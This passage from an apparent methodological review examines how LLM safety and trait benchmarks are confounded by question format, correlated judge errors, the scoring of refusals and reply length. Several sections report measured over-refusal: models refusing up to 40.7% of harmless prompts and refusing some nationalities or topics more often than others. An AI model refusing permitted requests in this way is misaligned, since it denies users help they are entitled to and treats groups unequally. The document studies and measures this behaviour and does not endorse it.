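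This is a severe failure of Campbell and Fiske's third criterion, and method effects are a natural explanation. But the benchmarks also define bias differently. BBQ uses questions about people in social situations, and a model loses points for choosing an answer that the passage doesn't support. The fairness test in DecodingTrust has the model predict whether people earn more than $50,000 and compares its predictions across groups. Gender and race scores from the same benchmark therefore share a definition of bias as well as a format.

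### Shared format against shared concept

When Desai and colleagues grouped benchmarks by the similarity of their rankings, most of the free-form benchmarks with LLM judges formed a cluster. SG-Bench, a safety benchmark, tests refusal in more than one format. Its multiple-choice part clustered with multiple-choice benchmarks for other concepts rather than with the judge-scored refusal benchmarks.

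They then used a partial Mantel test to compare the influence of format and concept. The test treats each pair of benchmarks as one observation and uses regression to predict the correlation between their rankings from whether they share a concept and whether they share a format. Each coefficient estimates how strongly one kind of match is associated with a higher correlation when the other is held fixed. Because every benchmark belongs to many pairs, the observations are not independent, so researchers shuffle the benchmarks repeatedly to see how often chance alone would produce a coefficient this large.

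| Coding of format | Coefficient for shared format | Coefficient for shared concept |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, free response with exact matching, or free response with an LLM judge | 0.275 | 0.138 |
| LLM judge or any other format | 0.526 | −0.058 |

The coefficient for sharing an LLM-judge format, 0.526, is much larger than the one for sharing a concept, but it would be large even if judges introduced no method variance. The test covered only benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and every judge-scored benchmark among them measures refusal. The only refusal benchmark scored without a judge is the multiple-choice part of SG-Bench, so dividing the set by format is almost the same as dividing refusal from capability. Reasoning and comprehension benchmarks also rank models in much the same way, so sharing a concept can explain little more once the regression has accounted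 for this division.

The judges also differ between benchmarks. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, SG-Bench and WildGuard each have a specialised judge model, and Qwen3-30B scored the others. Rescoring four benchmarks with Llama-3.3-70B left the gap between the two coefficients at 0.58. The peculiarities of one judge therefore can't explain the result, although a preference that many judges share could explain it.

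That leaves the multiple-choice part of SG-Bench as the only refusal benchmark with a different format. Its rankings correlated at about 0.5 with those of two reasoning benchmarks. This may be a format effect, but recognising the safer of two options may also require a different ability from refusing a dangerous request. The multiple-choice part doesn't seem to measure reasoning alone, because modelling it and each reasoning benchmark with separate abilities improved the item predictions by 0.035 and 0.030, more than for a typical pair of safety and capability benchmarks.

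Desai and colleagues also developed a relabelling test to check whether a benchmark has the right label. They take the benchmark's average correlation with benchmarks for another concept, ignoring signs, and subtract its average correlation with benchmarks for its own concept. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning than with bias, by 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). In one BBQ-style item, a passage says only that Maria and John often go to the gym, and the question is which of them is strong. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. The DecodingTrust fairness test correlated more strongly with knowledge than with bias, by 0.14. As a control, they tested OR-Bench, which measures unnecessary refusals, and its own label fitted at least 0.52 better than any capability label.

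But the relabelling test doesn't hold format constant. BBQ accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions a model answers correctly, and many reasoning scores are calculated the same way. Several of the other bias benchmarks measure differences in how a model treats groups. Part of the 0.15 could therefore come from the format BBQ shares with reasoning benchmarks.

### The same questions in two formats

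Changing the format while keeping the questions fixed avoids much of this ambiguity. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers and an LLM judge scored the open-ended ones, so the comparison changes both the task and the scoring. The table shows the share of non-sycophantic answers in each format, and the percentage-point gain from open-ended questions on the sycophancy items and on BBQ.

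| Model | Sycophancy items, multiple choice | Sycophancy items, open-ended | Gain on sycophancy items | Gain on BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% | 16.4 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | 2.9 | 9.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% | 31.4 | 4.2 |
| Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | 32.9 | 4.2 |

Removing the answer options lowered all five models' scores by 7 to 11 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The effect varied much more on the sycophancy items, where scores rose by 19.6 points on average, with gains ranging from 2.9 to 32.9 points. Opus 4.6 also replaced GPT-5.2 as the least sycophantic model. The scores in the two formats correlate at 0.71 across the five models.

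The format did not appear to help or hurt the same models on both traits, which it would have to do to create a false correlation. GPT-5.2 gained least on sycophancy and most on BBQ, and the two sets of gains correlate at −0.61. Five models are far too few for a firm conclusion, especially as all of them scored at least 97.5% on open-ended BBQ. But a format effect can be specific to one trait, in which case it lowers the agreement between two measures of that trait without making different traits appear related.

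The BBQ results are also relevant to the relabelling test. The models' scores spanned 6.7 points in multiple choice but only 2.5 points in open-ended answers, so reasoning ability may affect BBQ scores mainly through the multiple-choice format.

### LLM judges as a common source of error

The wording of a judge's instructions can change safety scores. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compares 12 prompts for a judge that scored the same replies from six models. For requests involving copyright, the measured rate of harmful replies varied by 39.6 percentage points. The order of the models changed much less. The average rank correlation between prompts (Kendall's tau) was 0.89, and the reversals mostly involved models with similar safety. Fine-tuned variants of one model may often be similarly safe, so the judge's wording could affect their ranking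 more than it affects a ranking of different companies' models.

Using more judges helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine LLM judges had an average correlation of 0.391. The number of independent judges that would be equally informative is

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

With the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only as much information as 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, independent judges. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, far more often than would be expected if their errors were independent.

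A judge's errors can also depend on which model it is scoring. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines this on questions with known answers. When a judge makes the same mistake as the model it is scoring, it marks the wrong answer as correct. As a result, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. A safety judge could make a similar error across many behaviours if it missed a kind of manipulation that some of the tested models also miss.

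A halo can also arise when one judge scores several traits from the same text. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measures it in essay scoring as the correlation between a rater's trait scores that remains after a statistical model has explained what it can. The median judge had a value of 0.19 on one set of essays and 0.37 on another, while the human raters had values of 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. No judge had a stronger halo than the more affected human rater. An earlier comparison in the same study had suggested the opposite, but it used different scoring instruments for judges and people. Halo estimates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

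Judges do not explain every high correlation between the benchmarks they score. After adjusting for knowledge scores, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between safety on harmful agent tasks and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. Both tests used graders from OpenAI, but both also measure compliance with harmful requests. When the researchers replaced the agent score with a refusal rate from a Gemini judge, the correlation fell only to 0.67.

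### Telling the explanations apart

Petrova and Burden acknowledge that 24 models are few for 37 behaviours and that LLM judges may share blind spots. They also point out that developers may have applied similar training to many behaviours at once. Capability is another possible explanation for the general factor, which correlated at 0.72 with a capability index across the 19 models that had a score. Capability would then account for about 52% of the factor's variance, but the correlation's 95% confidence interval, from about 0.40 to 0.89, corresponds to a range of 16% to 78%.

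Measuring every behaviour with a second method would separate method effects from other sources of variance. In the example with no method variance, behaviours would still correlate at 0.54 when measured by independent methods. In the example with 40% method variance, the correlation would fall to 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.14. A cheap first step would be to have human raters score some of the existing conversations and correlate their scores for one behaviour with the judge's scores for another. This would expose preferences that LLM judges share, but any effect of the scenarios would remain. To remove that effect, researchers would need a different task, such as a simulated office in which a program checks what the model deleted or sent.

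Developer practice is harder to distinguish from a general alignment factor, because it produces real correlations that would remain if the method changed. A company that trains its models against sycophancy, manipulation and privacy leaks will release models that do well on all three, even if none of these behaviours affects the others. Wang and colleagues found that developers differed in safety even after adjustment for their models' knowledge scores. The effect size for developer, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.34 for avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios and 0.57 for resisting jailbreaks. Hunter and colleagues tested directly whether behaviours affect one another by training one at a time in copies of a single model and measuring the others. Such copies have the same developer and usually similar capability, though their scores can still share method variance.

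When two refusal benchmarks agree only weakly on how they rank models, researchers could test why by writing each benchmark's prompts in both multiple-choice and free-form versions. They could score both versions by the same rule, for instance by having raters match each free-form reply to the nearest answer option. If the benchmarks then ranked models alike within each format, the original disagreement would have come from differences in format or scoring. If they still disagreed, and each gave repeatable rankings on its own, they would be measuring different things under the same name.

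Any of these comparisons would need more models than most studies have used. Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between recognising harmless agent behaviour and refusing harmful tasks in seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 when they tested 18 models. A quarter of the random groups of seven they drew from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in size, positive or negative.

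## Refusals, hedges and missing answers

Some replies contain no answer to score. Asked to choose between a guaranteed payment and a gamble, a model may say that it does not make financial decisions. The researcher still has to decide how to record that reply, and the decision matters most when models differ in how readily they refuse. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) found that refusal rates on harmless prompts ranged from 0.26% to 40.70% across 21 open-weight models. If fine-tuned variants also differ in this way, and refusals affect the scores on every test, readiness to refuse becomes a source of shared method variance.

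### Three scoring rules

Suppose variants A and B each take two 100-item tests, each measuring a different trait. A refuses 10 items per test and B refuses 40. On both tests, both variants give the desired answer on 60% of the items they answer.

| How a refusal counts | A's result on each trait | B's result on each trait |
|---|---|---|
| As the safe answer | 64% | 76% |
| As missing | 60% of 90 items | 60% of 60 items |
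| As its own outcome | 10 refused, 54 desired, 36 undesired | 40 refused, 36 desired, 24 undesired |

If r is the refusal rate and q is the share of desired answers among the items a variant answers, counting refusals as safe gives

score = r + (1 − r) × q

This is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.64 for A and 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.76 for B. B appears 12 points better on both traits, although its answers are no better than A's.

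Differences of this kind can create a large correlation between unrelated traits. Suppose the refusal rates of many variants average 25%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and q averages 60% on each trait, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Suppose also that the two traits and the refusal rate are all unrelated. If both tests count refusals as safe, the two scores correlate at about 0.53. If one test instead counts refusals as failures, as a test of factual accuracy might, the correlation is about −0.61, and there would seem to be a trade-off between the traits.

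Treating refusals as missing gives A and B equal scores only if the refused items resemble the answered ones. For example, if a test has 50 easy items and 50 hard ones, and both variants would give the desired answer on 80% of the easy items and 40% of the hard ones, both would score 60% if they answered everything. But if A refuses 10 hard items and B refuses 40, A scores 56 out of 90, or 62%, and B scores 44 out of 60, or 73%. If this happens on both tests, it produces the false correlation again.

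Researchers can avoid unequal item sets by dropping every item that any model refuses, but this removes the most sensitive questions for all models. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) excluded survey questions that at least one model refused completely. Two of these, about left-right political position and whether women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment, were also the two questions that people most often declined to answer.

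Requiring a minimum number of valid answers can discard a much larger share of the data than the share refused. In *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026), a Llama model refused 37 of 1,500 questionnaire items, or about 2.5%. The researchers kept a run only if it had at least 14 valid answers out of 16 for every trait, which excluded 5 of the 15 runs. If the respondents are fine-tuned variants, such a rule could remove the variants most inclined to refuse.

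Recording refusal as its own outcome keeps more information. If the researcher reports a refusal rate next to the score on answered items, readers can see that B's 60% comes from fewer items than A's. The 60% still describes a selected set of items, but the refusal rate shows how strong the selection could be and can be used in a later statistical adjustment. Al Hasan and Biswas had judges label each reply as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. Because judges often disagree about replies that fall between refusal and safe compliance, their measure of harmful compliance merges those two categories, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

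### One tendency to refuse, or several?

A single refusal rate describes a model well only if models that refuse one kind of request also tend to refuse others. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) asked whether a tendency to decline dangerous requests, which they call harmful refusal, is a single measurable trait. They used existing scores for 81 models from HELM Safety, a Stanford University benchmark suite.

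Four datasets in the suite might measure it. On three of them, average pass rates were between 92% and 94%, which left too little variation between models to analyse. The average on the fourth, HarmBench, was 67%. Stewart and colleagues analysed 398 of its items with item response theory, which predicts whether a respondent passes an item from the item's properties and the respondent's position on one or more dimensions. They compared versions of the item response model by their log-loss, a penalty for poor predictions, on held-out responses.

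The best one-dimensional version had a log-loss of 0.322. A version with separate dimensions for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text lowered this to 0.258 and did better in all five random splits of the data. Copyright items may differ from the others because reproducing a text depends on whether the model memorised it in training. But two dimensions still predicted better than one after the researchers removed these items, with a log-loss of 0.278 compared with 0.293.

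Using one overall score also made the developer seem to matter more. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on that score, 13 items still had different pass rates. When they matched them separately on their score for each of the three types of request, only one item did. Merging the types may have caused most of the apparent differences, although the separate scores could also have absorbed real differences between developers.

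Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave 16 models 315 prompts from the MultiJail dataset, covering 18 categories of harm, in ten languages. They ran each model at up to four randomness settings, for 61 configurations in total, and each configuration answered each prompt ten times. In an exploratory factor analysis, they found one dominant dimension, with 7.37 times the variance of the next. On a second dataset, XSafety, the ratio was 3.31, barely above the threshold of 3 that they had set for treating refusal as one-dimensional.

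The studies disagree partly because their item pools differ. MultiJail's categories are topics such as fraud, weapons and self-harm, and do not include copyright. When Stewart and colleagues divided HarmBench by topic, the topics other than copyright also correlated highly, generally at about 0.65 to 0.85. Both studies therefore suggest that a model that refuses requests about one kind of harm will usually refuse requests about others. The separation between direct requests and longer scenarios concerns the form of the task, and MultiJail's categories do not distinguish tasks by form.

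The two tests also measure different things. A ratio of variances shows whether one dimension is much larger than the next, while held-out prediction shows whether further dimensions add anything useful. Further dimensions can be useful even when the first is much larger. In HarmBench, direct requests and longer scenarios correlated at 0.785, and copyright correlated with them at 0.451 and 0.603. The largest dimension in these three correlations has about 3.9 times the variance of the next, which would also pass a threshold of 3, although a ratio based on three broad dimensions isn't strictly comparable with one based on individual responses.

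The choice of respondents probably made refusal look more uniform in the multilingual study. One model run at four randomness settings is close to a single respondent, so 61 configurations contain much less information than 61 separate models. The respondents also included eight configurations of Grok models without reasoning, which gave unsafe replies to 35.4% of the English prompts, while no configuration from another family exceeded 11.8% across all languages. A few respondents that do worse on every topic raise all the correlations between topics, even if the topics are uncorrelated among the other respondents.

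Collecting repeated answers also raises the first dimension's share of variance. In a simulation with only one true dimension, Zhang, Patel and colleagues found that this share was 24% with one answer per prompt and 73% with ten. HELM Safety has one score for each model and item, so a first dimension would look smaller there even if refusal were equally uniform. Having only one score per item cannot explain why separate dimensions predicted held-out responses better.

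A model that refuses most harmful requests may still answer harmless ones. If models differed only in a general readiness to refuse, those that refused more harmless prompts would comply with fewer harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas found a correlation of −0.032 between the two rates, but with 21 models the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, which rules out a very close relationship but not a moderate one. Two extreme models also shift the correlation in opposite directions. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-R1-7B almost never refused harmless prompts and complied harmfully on 29.7% of toxic ones, whereas Airavata-7B had high rates of both (40.7% and 11.7%).

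### Refusals that depend on the topic or persona

Refusals damage a comparison most when they fall unevenly across the groups or conditions being compared. Studies of social bias often drop refusals before scoring, which is reasonable because a two-line apology contains little to score. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) examines what this practice removes, using two sets of 360 responses from three small models. The prompts were about Americans and North Koreans, most of them described as having a mental health condition.

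Only Llama 3.1 8B refused. In the set about social situations, such as renting out a room, it refused 43 of 60 North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 American ones, a ratio of 2.15. In the set about practical decisions, such as housing assistance, it refused 58 of 60 North Korean prompts and 33 of 60 American ones, a ratio of 1.76. An analysis that drops refusals would miss this difference.

Adding the excluded refusals back distorted the bias scores further. Kashif and colleagues ran every refusal through seven bias scorers, including word lists and LLM judges. On the social prompts, one word list had rated responses about North Koreans 2.16 times as biased as those about Americans, and the ratio fell to 1.95 with refusals included. A Llama judge's ratio fell from 2.38 to 2.03. These scorers treated most refusals as unbiased, so including them made bias against the group that the model refused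 more often look smaller. A different word list showed a larger gap, but only because it split "can't" into two pieces and counted "can" as an offensive word.

A better judge would not solve this problem, because reading one reply at a time cannot show which group the model refuses more often. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias in completed answers. Their refusal data come from one model, and prompts about North Korea may trigger refusals because of sanctions rather than nationality. Al Hasan and Biswas found that the same model also refused unevenly on other topics. It refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, about twice its overall rate of 8.6% on the same benchmark.

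Persona prompts can sharply change refusal rates. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, asked gpt-oss-120B to divide points between its own group and another, a classic test of favouritism. Refusal rates ranged from 0% to 23.8% across conditions and were highest when the prompt named the experiment and gave the model no persona. Adding one sentence that described an agreeable persona cut refusals to 2.5%, and a disagreeable persona cut them to 1.9%.

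Each condition's favouritism score therefore comes from a differently selected set of trials. On a scale where zero means an even split, scores in the named, textbook version were at least 0.215 without a persona or with the agreeable one, and about 0.08 with the disagreeable one. A simple way to test how much the missing answers matter is to count every trial the model refused without a persona as an even split. This lowers the no-persona score by about 24%, to 0.16 or a little more, which is still twice the score for the disagreeable persona. The difference could disappear only if the refused trials would have favoured the other group.

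Refusals can also remove whole personas from the data. In *Behavioral Coherence*, Sharma, Mampally and colleagues (2025) had models complete a questionnaire on abortion stigma as 627 fictional women, three times each. Llama-3.1-8B refused at least once for 107 of the personas and every time for 17. Refusals were more common for personas who were under 19, very religious, or without a high-school education. The researchers averaged the valid runs for each persona, so only those 17 were missing from the model's scores, but they reported refusals separately.

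Losing 17 of 627 respondents probably changed little, but more refusals could have distorted the correlations between traits. All five models in the main analysis gave very religious personas higher scores for self-judgment. If most of these personas had refused, the remaining scores would have covered a narrower range, and self-judgment could have appeared less closely related to other traits than it was.

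### Hedges and partial answers

Many replies are neither refusals nor full answers. A model may begin with a disclaimer, give only general information, or change the subject politely. A yes-or-no refusal detector must classify each of these replies as a refusal or an answer, and variants that hedge to different degrees will gain or lose points depending on that classification.

Counting phrases is a poor way to detect guarded replies. Contreras counted refusal and deflection phrases in the models' replies, expecting the count to rise with human ratings of guardedness. Instead, the count correlated at −0.42 with the human ratings (95% confidence interval −0.65 to −0.12) and at 0.05 with the LLM judges' ratings. The requests invited degrees of caution rather than outright refusal, and the phrase list apparently picked up polite deflections that people did not consider guarded.

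Contreras therefore did not interpret the count. The count also correlated at 0.39 with self-reported guardedness, and a researcher who had skipped the comparison with human ratings might have taken this correlation as evidence that the questionnaire predicted behaviour.

Detectors can miss even plain refusals for trivial reasons. Kashif and colleagues initially missed 20 of Llama's refusals because the model wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe and their program searched for a straight one. All 20 were replies to North Korean prompts, so the error would have reduced the ratio of refusal rates from 1.76 to 1.15. Bose made the same mistake and at first recorded refusals as unreadable output. If fine-tuning changed a variant's punctuation, such a detector could show a change in refusals that never happened.

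LLM judges handle varied wording better, but they also miss implicit refusals. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a judge that often failed to recognise them in replies to questions designed to provoke biased or toxic answers. For those questions, the researchers checked whether the reply was biased or toxic instead of whether the model had refused.

Graded rubrics record partial answers, but researchers often convert the grades back to two categories. Zhang, Patel and colleagues used a scale on which 5 was a clear refusal and 4 was a partial refusal that gave only general, unusable information, and they counted both as safe. Stewart and colleagues counted a HarmBench item as passed only if both judges gave it a perfect score. A cautious partial answer could easily count as safe in one study and as a failure in the other. Keeping the full scale would show whether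 a variant had moved from refusing to hedging.

Missing answers can distort hedging rates as well as trait scores. Among the answered social prompts in the study by Kashif and colleagues, 28 of 160 responses about Americans opened with a reminder that the model was an AI, compared with 8 of 137 about North Koreans. Llama produced most of these disclaimers, and when it answered, it used them at similar rates for both groups (18 of 40 responses about Americans and 7 of 17 about North Koreans). But it answered fewer of the North Korean prompts, so fewer of its disclaimers were counted for that group.

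Some partial answers contain no sign of caution. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared safety-trained models with counterparts that lacked this safety behaviour, using harmless but sensitive-sounding questions in six languages. A judge chose the more helpful reply in each pair. The safety-trained models lost more often in most of the other languages than in English, and refusals explained little of this difference on two of the three benchmarks. When both models answered, the judge's reasons most often concerned how practical and complete the information was. Refusal rates and disclaimer counts would miss this loss of helpfulness.

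### When refusal is the trait

One objection to separating refusals from trait scores is that refusals are sometimes the behaviour being measured. A test of whether a model declines dangerous requests, or of whether it refuses unnecessarily, would make no sense if it treated refusals as missing answers. Researchers measuring these traits should count refusals in the score.

A general readiness to refuse can distort a safety score based on refusals, but including harmless requests helps, as reverse-keyed items do in a questionnaire. Suppose that training raises a variant's refusal rate from 90% to 96% on harmful requests and from 10% to 40% on harmless ones. The average of the two rates rises from 50% to 68%, while the gap between them shrinks from 80 points to 56. The variant now refuses more often and is worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A benchmark with only harmful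 requests would show a six-point improvement in safety.

For other traits, a refusal mostly hides the answer. A model that declines to comment on a user's poem has not shown whether it would have flattered the user, and one that refuses a lottery choice has not shown whether it prefers the certain payment. If these refusals were counted as desirable, scores for sycophancy and risk preference would partly measure how readily the model refuses. Bias belongs partly to both groups, because a single refusal may be no evidence of bias either way, but refusing one nationality more often than another is unequal treatment.

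Refusals are harder to classify when the trait is caution. When someone asks how to invest all their savings in a cousin's restaurant, a refusal to help could be extreme caution or a general habit of avoiding financial topics. Researchers can choose a classification in advance, then calculate the correlations under both. If caution and sycophancy correlate only when refusals count toward both scores, the correlation comes from refusals and provides little evidence about how the variants answer.

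A filter can determine which refusals are scored without anyone noticing. Hunter and colleagues discarded replies that their judge considered uninformative about a trait. A flat refusal would probably fail that filter for sycophancy but might pass it for caution. If so, training that made a variant refuse more would raise its caution score directly, but would affect its sycophancy score only by changing which replies were counted. Publishing the number of discarded replies for each variant and trait would let readers see where this might have happened.

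## Length and style in free-form answers

Two replies that give the same advice can differ greatly in length, formatting and tone. Fine-tuning often changes these features as a side effect. If a judge gives longer replies higher scores for both caution and sycophancy, the variants that write more will score higher on both, and the two traits will seem to rise together.

### What fine-tuning does to length and tone

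In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) trained three small instruction-tuned models on new facts about biomedicine or engineering. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens (words or word fragments), while the original models' answers to general instructions averaged about 340. The short style carried over to unrelated tasks. On IFEval, an instruction-following test, the median reply fell from 190 words to 20. Asked for an all-lowercase letter urging a friend to vote, one fine-tuned model wrote only "Please go and vote in the upcoming election."

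Across 60 fine-tuned models, those whose replies had shortened most also tended to lose most on tests of instruction following, mathematics and reasoning (rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.84). Standard fine-tuning lowered these three scores by 28 to 45 points on average, but lowered scores on the knowledge test MMLU by only 0.4 points. The models didn't have to write anything for MMLU, because the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer options. Programs marked the written tests, so a judge's preference for long answers can't explain the losses. The losses were partly due to format, since the share of replies on the reasoning test from which the program could extract no answer rose from 6% to 45%.

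Fine-tuning can also lengthen replies. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on people's ratings of chatbot answers. The fine-tuned model's first replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original model. Researchers can't always predict the direction of the change from the training data. In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025), fine-tuning that the researchers expected to shorten replies made them about 25% longer on two datasets.

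Tone can change after little training. In *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (2025), 100 examples were enough to make more than 90% of replies conversational, as measured by a reading-ease formula. Hunter and colleagues trained each variant on 50 demonstrations. If the demonstrations of one trait in such a study are longer or chattier than those of another, a variant could learn the style along with the trait.

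### How judges respond to length and formatting

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) traces the finding that LLM judges favour longer answers to a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues, and cites a 2024 study in which rich formatting swayed both LLM and human judges. But longer answers are often better, so a fair test of either preference needs pairs of answers that differ only in length or only in formatting.

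Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, built pairs of answers and gave them to five judges. In 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. Other pairs presented the same content in plain prose and in markdown, with headings, bullet points and bold text. Each number in the table is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the padded or markdown version, minus the share in which it chose the other version.

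| Judge | Preference for padding | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.68 |

Two people compared 30 of the formatting pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The gap is large, though two annotators are very few. Since the judges disagree about padding, a mixed panel might cancel some of the padding bias, but it would do little about the preference for markdown, which all five judges share to some degree.

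Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no length bias in 21 judges, including all five of Soumik's. On MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers, the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. Length may matter mainly as a tie-breaker, since Soumik made the two answers in each pair equally good, while ordinary answers often differ in quality. Variants of one model may often write equally good answers too, in which case Soumik's pairs are the better guide. The MT-Bench figure is surprisingly low, because even an unbiased judge should slightly favour longer answers if they tend to be better.

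Trait studies usually score one reply at a time instead of comparing two. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) examines this kind of scoring for medical answers. When the same judge scored several answers to the same question, a doubling of length was associated with a 0.59 increase in the rubric score. In six-turn conversations, the increase was 1.23. Some of the increase may reflect better content in the longer answers, since the study did not hold content constant.

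Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, describes a case in which longer answers apparently did deserve their higher marks. LLM judges marked exam answers against a rubric that usually included the official answer. Within a question, length and score correlated at about 0.6 to 0.7, but models that wrote more overall did not earn higher marks. Lin concludes that the judges had no preference for length itself. This may not hold for traits such as caution, which have no official answer to put in a rubric. When Lin removed the official answers and the marking criteria, agreement between judges fell from 0.880 to 0.628 and scores rose.

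### From length to correlated traits

A partial correlation is the correlation that remains between two scores after removing whatever a third variable can predict in each. For trait scores X and Y and reply length L, it is

r_XY·L = (r_XY − r_XL × r_YL) / √((1 − r_XL²) × (1 − r_YL²))

Suppose that caution and sycophancy scores correlate at 0.50 across variants, and that each correlates at 0.60 with average reply length. The partial correlation is then

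(0.50 − 0.60 × 0.60) / √(0.64 × 0.64) = 0.14 / 0.64 = 0.22

If length is related to the scores only because the judge likes long replies, more than half of the original correlation was an artifact.

In an experiment by Kirk and colleagues, a GPT-5.4 judge scored conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. Fine-tuning raised sycophancy by 0.50 points, relationship-seeking (acting as a friend rather than a tool) by 0.63 and specificity by 0.46. The fine-tuned models also wrote about 297 more characters per conversation, and all three traits correlated positively with length. The researchers did not adjust these increases for length, so it is unclear how much of each comes from longer replies.

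In one study, 530 participants had 1.31 times the odds of choosing the first reply of a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings over the original model's. Adjusting for length reduced this ratio to 1.02. For a model that also adapted to each person's own ratings, the same adjustment reduced the ratio from 1.46 to 1.14. Length can therefore account for most of an apparent difference between model variants, at least when people judge the replies.

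Contreras checked for the same problem in trait ratings of 25 released models. The LLM judges' verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for the human raters. Contreras regards this as a clear case of length bias, but noise explains part of the gap. The human ratings had a reliability of only 0.31, and correcting for this raises their correlation to 0.44 / √0.31, or about 0.79. With many more ratings, people might have followed word count almost as closely as the judges did. Length is also relevant to the trait itself, since the raters were judging whether a reply gave more information than the user asked for.

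Responsiveness is a better test, because raters judged whether a reply addressed the user's specific situation. Self-reports and judges' ratings correlated at 0.53 on this trait, and the correlation rose to 0.67 when Contreras controlled for average length, markdown density and the rate of exclamation marks. Agreement between humans and judges barely changed, from 0.59 to 0.58. Length and formatting therefore don't explain why the judges agreed with the models' self-descriptions.

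Exclamation marks explain about half of the surprising rise to 0.67. Models that described themselves as more responsive used fewer of them (r = −0.41), while the judges' ratings were almost unrelated to them (r = 0.05). With these values, the formula gives a partial correlation of 0.60 from this control alone. The control removes variation in the self-reports that was unrelated to the judges' ratings, so what is left matches those ratings better. Subtler features of style, such as warmth, could still contribute to the agreement. Contreras did not test whether the agreement would remain if every reply were rewritten in a standard style.

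### Four remedies

The simplest remedy is a length limit, but cutting replies short can remove the evidence for a trait. Suppose a model spends 100 words on a plan for investing in a cousin's restaurant, then adds, "But first set aside six months of living expenses." Cutting the reply at 100 words would make it look reckless. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* found that in about 19% of replies, the shortest sufficient answer did not come at the beginning.

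Asking the model to be brief avoids cut-off replies, but some variants may follow the instruction more closely than others, and a cautious variant may drop its caveats to save space. Limiting reply length in the training data doesn't guarantee equal length after training. The chatbots in the ratings data that Kirk and colleagues used had instructions to stay under 50 words, to control for length, but fine-tuning on those ratings still made replies longer.

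Another option is to have a language model rewrite every reply in one style before scoring. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), rewriting answers in a humorous style reduced one judge's bias toward its own answers from 8.4% to 5.9%. But rewriting can erase the trait being measured. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a rewriting prompt that bans hedges such as "might" and sets a target of 12 to 25 words per sentence. This makes sense for hiding whether a person or an AI wrote a peer review, but it would remove much of the evidence needed to score replies for caution.

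*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) includes a check that could detect such losses. It measures the gap between an LLM's decisions on stronger and weaker versions of consumer complaints, both with and without rewriting. Dividing the gap with rewriting by the gap without it shows how much sensitivity to the facts remains. The same check would work for traits. If a judge scores deliberately cautious and reckless replies 40 points apart before rewriting and only 10 points apart afterwards, rewriting has removed three-quarters of the signal.

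Matching pairs of answers on length avoids editing the text. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) controls for length when selecting pairs of answers to test judges for other biases, such as a preference for a certain emotional tone. Researchers could likewise compare only answers of similar length from two variants. But if one variant usually writes 60 words and the other 300, the answers that match will be unusual for at least one of them.

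Soumik's padding method avoids this selection. Researchers can pad a sample of replies without changing the advice, then score both versions on every trait. Any difference in scores shows how the judge responds to added length. The filler must be neutral, since extra sentences can easily sound hesitant or flattering.

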